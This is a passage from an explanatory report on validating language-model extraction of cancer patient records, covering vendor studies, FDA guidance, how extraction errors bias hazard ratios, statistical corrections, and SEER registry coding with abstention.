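The UK times are longer because Lhoste and colleagues counted from the diagnosis of metastatic cancer.

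Hankinson calls the US results "clinically interchangeable". They are close, but the medians in the first row differ by 0.9 months and their intervals barely overlap. If the two groups are treated as separate samples, the difference is about twice its standard error, so it probably isn't chance. The model's data may include different patients, or it may contain errors that lengthen survival. If death rates were constant over time, the gap would correspond to a hazard ratio of about 0.96 (24.4 ÷ 25.3) between two groups that ought to be the same. A gap that small would matter little in a trial of a drug that halves the death rate, but it might matter in a comparison of two similar drugs. The PARP inhibitor results agree almost exactly, but their intervals are more than three months wide, so the true values could differ by a month or two.

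Comparisons with Flatiron's own abstractors can't reveal errors that the abstractors make too. Lhoste and colleagues also compared their data with England's national cancer figures, which the company didn't produce. One-year survival was 98.9% against 97.7% for stage 3 cancer, and 85.4% against 84.3% for stage 4. In 2021, 18.6% of patients in the model's data already had metastases at diagnosis, compared with 16.4% in the registry, possibly because the hospitals in the dataset see sicker patients.

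Mbah, Ho and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on differences between groups of patients in *Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data*. They used models to extract the records of 25,055 women with a common type of metastatic breast cancer, and compared the results with those for 8,530 women whose charts people had abstracted. Black patients died at 1.27 times the rate of white patients in the model-extracted data (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.36) and at 1.34 times the rate in the human-abstracted data (1.21 to 1.48). The corresponding estimates for rural areas were 1.14 and 1.13. The model-extracted data covered almost three times as many patients and so gave narrower intervals, which is the main reason to accept slightly more errors.

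Still, this test shows only that the model found suitable patients and dated their diagnoses well enough. Race and place of residence usually come from fixed fields, so the test doesn't check hazard ratios for things the model had to read in the notes, such as a tumour's receptor status. Matching survival curves don't show that an adjusted hazard ratio is right either. Replication also requires a known answer, and customers mostly buy the data to answer new questions.

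### Finding the date a cancer got worse

Unlike death, cancer progression often has no definite date. Cohen told Borfitz (2025), in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*, that doctors document progression mainly for billing and to justify their decisions, and that their notes can contradict each other or leave it out. Flatiron's older software couldn't get the dates right because many of the dates in a chart refer to past or planned events.

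In July 2025, Flatiron Health presented a test of a Claude model from Anthropic on 14 types of cancer. The model had to find each progression and its date in the notes. Flatiron scored the model and one abstractor against a second abstractor's answers, then compared progression-free survival in the two sets of data. Flatiron Health (2025) announced that the model's F1 scores were similar to the experts' and that the survival estimates were "nearly identical". The study summary, *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (2025), makes a slightly weaker claim, that the model approached expert performance. Neither the announcement nor the summary gives the F1 scores or the survival times, so readers can't judge how close the results were or compare the gaps with those in the prostate data.

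The model did worse on endometrial cancer, melanoma, and hepatocellular carcinoma (the most common liver cancer). The team traced this to confusion between tests that first establish that a cancer is advanced and tests that show it getting worse. In a hypothetical case, a surgeon removes a woman's early melanoma in 2022. A scan in March 2025 shows that it has spread to her lungs, so she is diagnosed with advanced cancer, and she starts a new drug in April. In May her doctor writes that the melanoma "has progressed to the lungs", referring to the March scan. If the model records a progression in May, her progression-free survival will be recorded as one month, even if the drug is working. Abstractors struggled with the same kind of chart, Cohen said, and the error analysis led the company to give both them and the model clearer instructions.

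In a separate study of breast cancer diagnoses, Flatiron also checked whether errors were equally common across patient groups. Recall was higher for Black patients than for white patients, but lower for people aged 75 and over. Cohen suggested that some older patients spend the winter in Florida and see a doctor there whose notes never reach their usual clinic. A better prompt can't recover notes the clinic doesn't have. If a model misses older patients, a study using its data will include too few of them, and survival will probably look better than it is.

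### Other companies' tests and outside checks

Tempus AI, a Chicago company that sequences tumours and works with patient records, ran a comparable test on lung cancer. In *Evaluation of large language model (LLM)-based clinical abstraction of Electronic Health Records* (Manghnani, Mo and colleagues, 2025), two abstractors who didn't know they were part of a study read the records of 222 patients, which averaged 248 pages each. For each question, the software first picked 16 short snippets from the record and gave them to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o couldn't answer from these, Gemini 1.5 Pro got the whole record. Both models are now well behind the current ones.

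| Fields | Model gave a value, where both abstractors had | Agreement with each abstractor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birth date, sex, race, smoking | 91.8% | 0.96–1 |
| Stage, tumour type, year of diagnosis | 92.5% | 0.92–0.98 |
| Tumour markers tested by other laboratories | 84.0% | 0.87–1 |
| First treatment and its start date | 88.8% | 0.81–0.86 |

The agreement score is Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance and equals one when agreement is perfect. The team calculated it only for patients where the model gave an answer, so it doesn't count omissions. Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of how often the model both answered and agreed. For the first treatment this is between 72% and 76%, lower than either column alone.

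The model also filled in some fields that the abstractors had left blank, including 38.5% of those for tumour markers. Most of these values weren't invented. The rules asked only for results from other laboratories, and the model often included Tempus's own. Such a result might be true, but a researcher who combined the field with Tempus's laboratory data would count the same test twice.

The Tempus study is closest to VALID's first pillar, but its results include neither a survival analysis nor the agreement between the two abstractors, which is needed to measure the gap between the model and a person. On the hardest fields, dates and drugs, the two companies' results can't be compared directly, because Flatiron published differences between F1 scores and Tempus published agreement coefficients.

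Tempus has since reported a newer system in *An agentic AI workflow for automated high fidelity curation of cancer diagnosis*. Reviewers rechecked the cases where the model and the human labels disagreed and corrected mistakes in the labels, which raised the F1 score for tumour type by 0.05 to 0.96. Human labels contain errors, so some of the rise reflects real accuracy. But rechecking the disagreements alone can only raise the model's score or leave it unchanged, because nobody finds the cases where the model and the label share a mistake. A fair review would also recheck a random sample of the agreements. ConcertAI, a rival, treated human abstraction as the gold standard when it tested its models on 13 types of tumour, according to *Training and validation of CARAai*.

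All of these companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Flatiron's employees wrote the prostate, breast and progression studies, using the company's own records, rules and abstractors. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the company did publish results for the three cancers on which its model struggled. But a buyer with only the finished table can repeat the second and third pillars but not the first, which requires the charts.

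No outside group appears to have published a replication of Flatiron's tests. The closest is the Stanford study by Dickerson and colleagues, which also found matching median survival, but in only 100 patients at one centre. *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records for Breast and Colorectal Cancer Progression* (2025) tested older language models on records from Manitoba, Canada. The best two found 87% to 94% of breast cancer progressions but only 73% to 79% of colorectal ones. These results support Flatiron's finding that performance depends on the type of cancer, but they are weak evidence about current models.

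*Evaluation of Real-World Tumor Response Derived From Electronic Health Record Data Sources* (2024) studied whether health records can show how lung tumours respond to chemotherapy. The non-profit Friends of Cancer Research worked on it with staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and several data companies, including Flatiron, Tempus, and ConcertAI. A similar group could run a more neutral test of the companies' models by giving them all the same charts and using a reference standard that none of the companies had written.

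### What the FDA asks for

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires the FDA to consider how data from health records, insurance claims, and registries can support its decisions on drugs. In July 2024, the FDA finalized its guidance on using health records and claims. It recommends that the sponsor, the company applying for approval, show that the data suit the question and validate the variables the study depends on, such as the treatment and the outcome. If software extracts these variables from free text, the sponsor should describe in the study protocol how the software works and how well it performed in testing.

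A second document covers AI more generally. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies when a model produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness, or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery or office tasks such as drafting a submission. The agency proposes seven steps, which would work like this for an external control arm:

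1. Define the question, such as whether a new drug delays progression compared with the usual treatment.
2. Define what the model does. Here it finds progression dates for the control patients, and nobody rereads the charts.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Write a plan for testing the model in this role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this role.

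The third step is the most relevant to ranking uses by risk. The FDA looks at how much the decision depends on the model's output and how serious a wrong decision would be. Research uses vary in risk. A study that counts how many patients receive a drug may use the same dates from the same database as a control arm that supports the drug's approval, but the control arm calls for much stricter testing. The sponsor can lower the risk by having abstractors check every progression date in the control arm, so that the decision depends less on the model.

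The guidance sets no minimum accuracy, so Flatiron's gap of about two points doesn't by itself meet or violate it. The FDA does expect the data used to develop a model to be reliable, which it defines as accurate, complete, and traceable. None of VALID's three pillars measures traceability, the ability to follow a value back to its source. The inflammatory bowel disease pipeline described earlier made its values traceable by returning a citation with each one.

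The FDA's AI guidance is a nonbinding draft. The agency issued it in January 2025, and its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in mid-2026. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten broader principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. Sponsors have used AI without waiting for final guidance, and the FDA's drug centre received more than 500 submissions with an AI component between 2016 and 2023. Separate FDA rules apply to software that advises doctors about individual patients.

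## What extraction errors do to a survival analysis

A few hundred wrong entries in a table of 10,000 patients may do no harm if they cancel out, which depends on what the researcher calculates. Suppose a model reads the records of 10,000 cancer patients, 3,000 of whom have a certain tumour marker, and notes whether each patient has it. With 90% recall and 95% specificity, it misses 300 patients with the marker and wrongly marks 350 without it. These errors nearly cancel in a simple count, since the model reports 3,050 patients with the marker, or 30.5% instead of 30%.

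Suppose that patients with the marker die at 0.70 times the rate of the others, and the researcher wants to estimate that hazard ratio from the model's labels. The 350 false positives raise the death rate in the group labeled as having the marker, and the 300 missed patients lower it in the other group. Both kinds of error make the groups' death rates more alike, so here their effects add up, and the estimate comes out at about 0.74.

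Extraction errors do more damage when the marker is rare, because the model's precision falls as prevalence falls. If 5% of the patients have the marker, more than half of those the model labels as having it don't, and the estimated hazard ratio is about 0.84.

Adding patients doesn't remove this bias, because a larger marked group contains the same mixture. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that a systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study. Here the individual mistakes are random, but their effect on the hazard ratio is systematic. With the rare marker and 1,000 deaths, a rough 95% confidence interval would run from 0.68 to 1.04, which just includes the true value. With 10,000 deaths it would run from 0.79 to 0.90, which excludes the true value.

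Random errors in a feature usually pull its estimated effect towards zero, though *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists exceptions, such as features with more than two categories. Random errors in one feature can also create a false effect for another. Suppose a drug does nothing, but doctors give it mostly to severely ill patients, who die at twice the rate of the rest. Severe illness affects 70% of the patients on the drug and 30% of the others. A researcher tries to compare patients of equal severity, using a model that identifies severe illness with 90% recall and 90% specificity. Because the model puts some patients in the wrong severity group, the drug appears to raise the death rate by 9% among patients marked severe and by 15% among the rest.

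### Working back to the true hazard ratio

*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) derives a correction for the Cox model, the standard method for estimating hazard ratios while adjusting for other features. The correction uses the calibration slope, which is how much the true value changes on average when the extracted value increases by one unit. For a yes/no feature, the slope is the share of patients marked as having the feature who truly have it, minus the share of unmarked patients who truly have it.

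The Cox model works with the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and the log that a researcher gets from extracted data is approximately the true log times the slope. For the two markers above:

| | 30% have the marker | 5% have the marker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked patients who have it | 2,700 of 3,050 (88.5%) | 450 of 925 (48.6%) |
| Unmarked patients who have it | 300 of 6,950 (4.3%) | 50 of 9,075 (0.6%) |
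| Calibration slope | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Log of the true hazard ratio, 0.70 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Log of the estimate (true log × slope) | −0.30 | −0.17 |
| Estimated hazard ratio | 0.74 | 0.84 |

To recover the true hazard ratio, the researcher divides the observed log hazard ratio by the slope. This gives −0.30 ÷ 0.84 = −0.36 for the common marker and −0.17 ÷ 0.48 = −0.35 for the rare one. Both correspond to a hazard ratio of 0.70.

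With several extracted features, the slopes form a table, because an error in one feature can carry information about another. The correction then becomes

corrected logs = (**B**ᵀ)⁻¹ × estimated logs,

where **B** is the table of slopes. It needs only the output of ordinary Cox software and the slopes, so a researcher who bought the data and never saw a chart can apply it.

The formula leaves out a second term that shrinks as extraction gets more accurate. Suppose that each year 7 in 100 patients with the rare marker die and 10 in 100 without it, a true ratio of 0.70. Of the patients labelled as having the marker, 48.6% really have it, so that group starts with a death rate of 8.54 per 100, against 9.98 in the unlabelled group. The observed ratio starts at 0.86, where the formula predicts 0.84, and the correction turns it into 0.72. The observed ratio moves towards 0.84 during follow-up,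 as patients without the marker die sooner. For the common marker, the same calculation gives a corrected ratio of 0.704. The correction is therefore nearly exact when the labels are good, and it removes most of the bias when they are poor.

Sondhi also assumes that the Cox model fits the true data, that patients who leave the study early have the same risk of death as similar patients who stay, and that extraction errors do not depend on the outcome. Sondhi further assumes that the true values are linearly related to the extracted ones, which is only an approximation for yes/no features in a model with several features.

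The correction assumes that the outcome and its date are correct, and this assumption rules out more uses than any other. It is reasonable for deaths from a registry but not for cancer progression, which Flatiron's models read from notes. Sondhi works out part of what happens when the assumption fails. If the model misses events at the same rate for everybody, the study loses precision without becoming biased. False events pull the hazard ratio towards 1. The correction also doesn't cover studies restricted to patients whom the model marked as having some feature, which is how many studies choose their patients.

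In the first of two simulations, 1,500 patients had four extracted features with linked errors. Each of the 500 runs estimated the slopes from a separate validation sample of 300. One yes/no feature, which the simulated extraction got right 76% of the time, had a true hazard ratio of 1.65. The uncorrected estimate was typically about 1.28 and the corrected one about 1.62. Only 3.8% of the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The correction raised this to 90%, and to 94.4% once Sondhi also allowed for uncertainty in the slopes. For a feature with almost no initial bias, the correction made the estimates slightly worse because it added uncertainty.

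The second simulation deliberately violated the straight-line assumption. Even when the violations were mild, the intervals for the two yes/no features contained the true value only about 88% of the time. This figure is more relevant to the extraction studies so far, because most of their fields are yes/no or categories.

Sondhi also tried the correction on 5,000 real intensive-care patients from the public MIMIC-IV database, with artificially added errors. Flipping 15% of the answers gave a slope of 0.64 for diabetes and 0.55 for chronic lung disease, so the same error rate affected the two features differently. The correction brought every hazard ratio closer to the truth. Nobody has yet shown that it works on the errors of a real language model, which may be harder to correct than random flips.

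### Equal scores, different bias

Sondhi calls VALID, Flatiron's testing method, the most complete of its kind, but objects that researchers can't use it to judge how reliable a hazard ratio will be. Two models with identical recall, precision and F1 can bias the hazard ratio differently, because those scores don't depend on which patients' data contain the errors.

In a hypothetical study of 2,000 patients, half take a drug that has no effect. In each half, 500 patients have severe disease, which doubles the death rate. Two language models are used to identify the severe cases from the patients' records. Each misses 100 of the 1,000 and has no false positives.

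| | Severe cases found, on the drug | Severe cases found, not on the drug | Recall | Precision | Drug's hazard ratio among patients marked "not severe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses spread evenly | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 90% | 100% | 1.00 |
| All misses among patients on the drug | 400 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 90% | 100% | 1.17 |

With the second model, the patients marked "not severe" include 100 severe cases among those who take the drug and none among those who don't, so the drug looks harmful. A pattern like this could arise if the notes of treated patients contain more detail about the treatment and less about the disease.

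VALID's third pillar, repeating a known analysis, could catch this only in the analyses that the vendor repeats. Sondhi therefore proposes that vendors also publish a short list of figures from their validation samples:

| What the vendor reports | What the researcher uses it for |
| --- | --- |
| The full table of calibration slopes | Correcting the hazard ratios |
| Two further tables, for the scatter around the slopes and the spread of the extracted values | Widening the confidence intervals to allow for a small validation sample |
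| One number for how uncertain the true values remain once the extracted ones are known | Judging whether the term that the formula leaves out could matter |

This would take a company like Flatiron little extra work. It already has test sets in which a person and the model extracted the same fields, and the slopes come from ordinary regressions on those pairs. The harder problem is that abstractors make mistakes too. Suppose the reference answers for the common marker had a recall of 95% and a specificity of 98%, with errors independent of the model's. The measured slope would be 0.78 instead of 0.84, and the correction would overshoot to a hazard ratio of 0.68.

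### Correcting many machine labels with a few charts

A team that can open the charts has another option. It can have experts check a random sample, measure the model's errors there, and subtract them from the result for everyone. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain when it works. To estimate the share of patients with a condition, the formula is

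estimate = average machine label in the unchecked records + average of (expert's answer − machine label) in the checked records.

Suppose the same model labels 10,000 records that nobody checks and another 500 that experts check. If 30% of patients have the condition, the model marks 30.5%. In the 500 checked records, experts find the condition in about 30% and the model in about 30.5%, so subtracting the 0.5-point difference gives an estimate of 30%. If 5% have the condition, the model marks 9.25%, nearly twice the true share. In the checked records, the model overcounts by an average of 4.25 points, and subtracting that gives an estimate of 5%.

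Those are averages over many possible samples of 500. The estimate from any one sample will be off by chance, and the standard error measures how far off it typically is. The table gives the expected estimate, with the standard error in percentage points.

| | 30% have the condition | 5% have the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 machine labels alone | 30.5% (0.46) | 9.25% (0.29) |
| 500 charts alone | 30% (2.05) | 5% (0.97) |
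| Basic correction | 30% (1.23) | 5% (1.05) |
| Tuned correction | 30% (1.16) | 5% (0.76) |

For the common condition, the basic correction is as precise as checking about 1,400 charts. For the rare one, it is slightly less precise than using the 500 charts alone. In that case the model misclassifies 5.25% of patients, which is more than have the condition, so estimating its error rate is as uncertain as counting the cases directly. Song and colleagues give the general rule that, when the checked sample is a small part of the whole, the basic correction helps only if the variance of the machine labels is less than twice their covariance with the truth. For the common condition, the variance is 0.212 and twice the covariance is 0.357. For the rare one, they are 0.084 and 0.081.

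The tuned version, PPI++, fixes this by multiplying every machine label by a number between 0 and 1 before applying the formula. A value of 0 ignores the model and a value of 1 gives the basic correction. The best value for the rare condition is 0.46, just under the calibration slope of 0.48, and with it the 500 charts give about the same precision as 820 charts would without the model. In large samples, tuning guarantees an estimate at least as precise as one from the charts alone.

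For the common condition, the uncorrected machine labels come closest to the truth, because their bias of half a point is smaller than the uncertainty that correction adds. The errors do average out for that one count, but the researcher can't know that without checking some charts, and the same labels still give a hazard ratio of 0.74 when the true value is 0.70.

The method makes no assumption about how good the model is, but it requires that the checked charts are a random sample of the same population and that nobody used them to develop the model. Song and colleagues call using the same charts for both development and correction double-dipping. For a language model, that should include rewriting the prompt until it does well on the charts later used for the correction, because the errors measured on those charts would then be too small.

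Asking the model for a probability instead of a yes or no can also help. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) compared the two on three collections of social-science texts, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model Qwen3-32B. With yes-or-no labels, the basic correction gave larger errors than the human labels alone on two of the collections, for all three models. Using probabilities reduced the basic correction's error by 3% to 21%. A more elaborate correction, which learned from the human labels how to use the probabilities, gave smaller errors than the human labels alone in all nine comparisons. The results may differ for medical charts, but a probability such as 60% is a natural label for a chart that mentions "possible early heart failure".

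### When errors depend on the outcome

So far the model has made mistakes equally often in patients who died and patients who survived. Differential error, which depends on the outcome or the patient's group, can bias a result in any direction.

In a hypothetical cohort of 10,000 patients, 3,000 have a feature that makes no difference to survival, so exactly 20% die with or without it. The model never records the feature in a patient who lacks it. Among patients who have the feature, the model finds it in 95% of those who survive but only 80% of those who die.

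| | Marked | Unmarked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Died | 480 | 1,520 |
| Survived | 2,280 | 5,720 |
| Share who died | 17.4% | 21.0% |

The useless feature seems to cut the risk of death by 17%. Overall recall is 92%, precision is 100%, and the F1 score is 96%, which would count as good in most of the extraction studies described so far. If the model instead found the feature in 95% of those who died and 80% of the survivors, the feature would seem to raise the risk by 20%. The calibration slope can't fix either result, because Sondhi's correction assumes that such errors don't occur.

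*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the same warning for outcomes that a language model extracts. If a researcher uses a model to find side effects of a new antibiotic, the comparison is unbiased only if the model's errors average zero in every combination of treatment and length of stay. Because different models make different mistakes, the result may also depend on the choice of model.

One likely cause of differential error is that sicker patients have longer records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics in New York. Those with life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and about seven times as many days with drug orders. If models read long records less accurately, they will make more mistakes on the patients who are more likely to die.

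The evidence that models make more errors on longer records is mixed. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), models answered questions about clinical decisions in obstetrics and gynaecology, and accuracy fell steadily as the history grew longer. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) found more mistakes when a patient had more discharge summaries. The position of a fact in the record may be part of the reason. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) measured 59.5% accuracy for facts about a quarter of the way through a record and 37.6% for facts about three-quarters through, with wide uncertainty around both. However, the average drop in accuracy across the whole middle of the record was only two points.

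Good models lose little on records of moderate length. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared the shortest quarter of records with the longest, which ran to almost 27,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.4% on the shortest quarter and 93.8% on the longest. A Finnish version of Llama fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the long records exceeded its input limit. The quarters also differed in patients and questions, so length may not explain all of either drop. *MedicalBench* (2026), whose task is closest to extraction, found almost no relation between note length and accuracy (a correlation of 0.02). But it tested single notes, and a dying patient may have hundreds.

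Longer records could also help the model. A condition that 30 notes mention is harder to miss than one in a single note, so both recall and false positives might be higher in sick patients. A researcher can't safely guess the direction of the bias and has to measure recall separately for patients who died and patients who survived. That takes many charts, because a random sample of 500 from the invented study would include only about 30 patients who had the feature and died, and chance alone could move their measured recall by 14 points either way.

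After a patient has a blood clot, doctors ask about earlier clots and relatives with clots, and write down the answers. A model that reads the whole chart will find these risk factors more often in patients who had a clot, even if they were equally common in other patients. Giving the model only the notes from before the start of follow-up removes this problem, but it also removes facts that doctors recorded late.

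### A false finding, and a limited chart review

In *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026) studied 1,026 cancer patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago who took immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour but can also make it attack healthy organs. They asked whether patients who already had an autoimmune disease were more likely to suffer such side effects.

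The hazard ratio calculated from diagnosis codes was 1.53 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.09), so a researcher using only the codes would have reported a raised risk. The ratio calculated from the charts, all of which clinicians had reviewed, was 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29), which is no sign of extra risk. A doctor who relied on the codes might have unnecessarily withheld a cancer drug from patients with autoimmune disease.

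The codes agreed with the charts on whether a patient had an autoimmune disease in 92.2% of patients, but mostly because few patients had one. The codes identified 26% of the 80 patients who did. They identified 85% of the patients who had the side effects, but also wrongly marked two-thirds of those who didn't.

These errors pushed the estimate away from 1, whereas random errors would have pulled it towards 1. The paper doesn't explain why, but patients who see doctors more often may collect more codes of every kind, including those for autoimmune disease and side effects. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists linked errors of this sort among its exceptions. The labels came from billing codes, not a language model, but a model that reads the notes would also find more of everything in patients with more notes.

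Xie and colleagues then hid the chart answers for most patients and tested whether a small number of charts could give the right result. Their method, MAPS, extends prediction-powered inference to hazard ratios and allows errors in both the feature and the outcome. It first estimates the hazard ratio from the checked charts alone, then runs the analysis with codes twice, once on the checked patients and once on the others. A gap between the two code-based results suggests that the checked patients happen to be unusual, so MAPS adjusts the first estimate by a share of the gap. The share is larger when the codes follow the chart answers more closely.

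Over 100 repetitions, the average estimates stayed close to those from the full chart review. Precision improved modestly. With about 15% of patients' charts fully checked, the confidence interval for autoimmune disease was 6% narrower than with those charts alone, roughly the gain from checking another 20 charts. For one class of drug it was 23% narrower. Nearly all of the benefit came from the chart review, because the codes missed three-quarters of the cases and so added little information. Better labels from a language model should add more, though Xie and colleagues didn't test any.

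MAPS suits researchers who have charts that somebody has checked, and it can handle errors that depend on the outcome. Researchers who have only the vendor's summary figures can use Sondhi's correction, but it fails if such errors are common.

### Predictions tolerate more noise

Some uses of extracted data seem to work even when the data contain many errors. In *Dementia-R1*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from Korean clinic notes which patients would have dementia months later. Another model first extracted scores on memory and dementia scales from the notes, and the small model was trained to forecast those scores before it was trained to predict dementia. An expert audit of 600 notes found 589 of the extracted scores (98.2%) correct.

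The team then deliberately corrupted the practice scores in a subset of 1,000 training examples. They measured the final model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with dementia above a random patient without it. The AUROC was 79.5% with no scores corrupted and 79.0% with 70% corrupted. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training method, in which the model makes eight attempts at each forecast and learns from the differences between them. When the target is absurd, all eight attempts miss and none is better than another, so the model learns nothing from that example.

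This is weaker evidence than it looks. Even with no corruption, 71% of the examples taught the model nothing, and its result of 79.5% was no better than the 79.9% achieved in the main experiment by a version that skipped the practice stage. If clean scores from those 1,000 examples weren't helping, corrupting them could do little harm. The team also left the labels for the final task, dementia or no dementia, uncorrupted.

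Labels with errors that bias an estimate can still be useful for prediction. Suppose a hospital uses the model's labels for the common tumour marker to forecast survival. Patients the model marks die at about 0.74 times the rate of patients it doesn't mark. This differs from the corrected figure of 0.70 because some marked patients don't have the marker. The hospital should use 0.74, since 0.70 would make its forecasts for marked patients too optimistic. A researcher who wants to know how the marker affects survival needs 0.70. The hospital's figure also holds only for that model and that mix of patients, so switching to a more accurate model would make the old forecasts wrong.

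## Cancer registries, quality reports and trial screening: sending doubtful records to people

Statistical methods can correct an average or a hazard ratio, but they leave errors in the individual records. That isn't enough for a population cancer registry, which tries to record every cancer diagnosed in a region and supplies the records to many people for different calculations. Registries have therefore let software code only the reports it is likely to get right and given the rest to staff, an approach known as abstention.

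Most classifiers produce a score with each answer, and a higher score usually means a better chance that the answer is right. The registry picks a threshold and accepts only the answers that score above it. Suppose a model assigns a cancer type to 1,000 pathology reports (a pathologist's written findings on a tissue sample), with these invented results:

| Lowest score accepted | Coded by software | Wrong among them | Accuracy | Left for staff |
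| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 1,000 | 170 | 83.0% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 750 | 53 | 92.9% | 250 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 13 | 97.4% | 500 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 99.0% | 700 |

Every row uses the same model. A registry that wants 97% accuracy would set the threshold at 0.95 and send half of its reports to staff.

The 97.4% accuracy is an average, and accuracy is lower for the reports nearest the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 accepts 200 more reports, and ten of them (5%) are wrong. Staff would also get about 33 of their 500 reports wrong at the 6.57% error rate from the pooled studies of chart abstraction, and perhaps more, because they would have the harder half.

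### Coding pathology reports for the US registry programme

The National Cancer Institute's SEER programme (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results) collects data from registries that cover about 48% of the US population. Since 2017, the institute and the Department of Energy's national laboratories have been building software to read pathology reports for SEER, in a project called MOSSAIC. The registries need the cancer's site, subsite, histology (cell type), behaviour (such as benign or malignant) and side of the body.

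The institute requires software to be more than 97% accurate before it can be used, according to *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from Los Alamos and Oak Ridge national laboratories, trained and tested a research model on 1.04 million reports that people had already coded. They added "abstain" as a possible answer for each field and tuned the model until the answers it did give reached the target.

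| Field | Possible values | Accuracy with no abstention | Share declined to reach 97% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site | 70 | 91.8% | 17.5% |
| Subsite | 325 | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Histology | 599 | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| Side of the body | 7 | 91.7% | 21.5% |
| Behaviour | 4 | 98.0% | 0.3% |
| All five together | | 52.2% | 87.3% |

The model had to leave seven in eight reports to people to get whole rows right 97% of the time. A model answering an easier question can leave far fewer. In slides from March 2024, Hanson and Hsu, who work on the project at Oak Ridge and the National Cancer Institute, showed that a model looking only for metastases raised its accuracy from 90% to 94% by declining 9% of reports.

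Abstention improves accuracy by picking out the reports to leave alone, without making the model any better at reading. *Why I'm not Answering* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, compared the abstaining model with an ordinary one on the reports that the abstaining model had kept, and their accuracy was statistically identical. The abstaining model was meant to reach 95% accuracy while declining no more than half of the reports, but it missed that target on histology, subsite and tumour grade.

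A better model could code more of the declined reports, but probably not all of them, because the model is given one report at a time. Registrars often work from several documents, and the coding rules for lung cancer can depend on facts outside the report. For example, if a pathologist writes only that a tumour is "consistent with" adenocarcinoma, the registrar needs to know whether a doctor confirmed the diagnosis or treated the patient for it.

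The reports the model declined are not a random sample. The 2025 model coded none of the reports for two less common diagnoses, non-small cell lung carcinoma with no further type and mixed ductal and lobular breast carcinoma. It kept about 40% of the reports on ductal breast cancer, the most common breast type, but only 12% of those on lung adenocarcinoma. The full data had 3.5 times as many reports on ductal breast cancer as on lung adenocarcinoma, and the reports the model kept would have 11.5 times as many. This does no harm at a registry where people code the remainder. A research group without such staff might drop the declined records and analyse the rest, which would be coded very accurately but would not represent the full set of patients.

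The registries use a different model, and the rules for it are in SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter of the manual for registry staff:

1. If the software has the highest confidence in the report as a whole, it codes the report. In this group, accuracy is above 97% for each field and for all fields combined.
2. If it is confident about every field separately but not about the whole report, it codes most such reports and sends a random sample to staff as a quality check. The sample was 10% in the flow chart that registries saw at a 2023 workshop (SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools*).
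3. If it isn't confident about one or more fields, a person codes the report and sees up to three suggestions for each field. The manual warns that all of them may be wrong.

Under these rules, the quality sample comes only from the second group. If accuracy in the first group fell, for instance because a large laboratory changed the layout of its reports, the sample wouldn't show it directly.

The share of reports that the software codes has grown more slowly than the project hoped. It was 17.5% in early 2023 (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2023). Hanson and Hsu reported 23% to 27% a year later, with a goal of 50% by the end of 2024. Hanson (2024) reported about 32% in September 2024, or about 270,000 reports, with accuracy above 98%. In 2025 the share was still about 30%, according to *PathLlama* (Krawczuk, Gounley and colleagues, 2025).

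Estimates of the time saved vary too much to rely on. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated 46,000 working hours a year in 2023, and Hanson and Hsu estimated about 14,000 in 2024. The time from diagnosis to processing the report fell from 22 months to 14, according to the laboratory's *ORNL research helps cut cancer pathology reporting time*, and the next goal is two months.

The US health department's AI inventory lists the MOSSAIC project as neither "rights-impacting" nor "safety-impacting" (HHS's *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*). Such a system is usually ranked as a low-risk administrative use, but this one must be more accurate than the 82% that the Tennessee team thought sufficient for research, and people do most of the coding.

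### Language models in the registries

The deployed SEER system is a neural network trained only to sort pathology reports, not a large language model. Krawczuk and colleagues tested a replacement by training the open model Llama 3 8B on about four million reports. Scores improved only slightly when every report counted equally but much more when every category did, especially for histology and subsite, so the gain was mainly on rare cancers. Reports of these cancers now go to staff, so a model that handled them well could raise the automated share.

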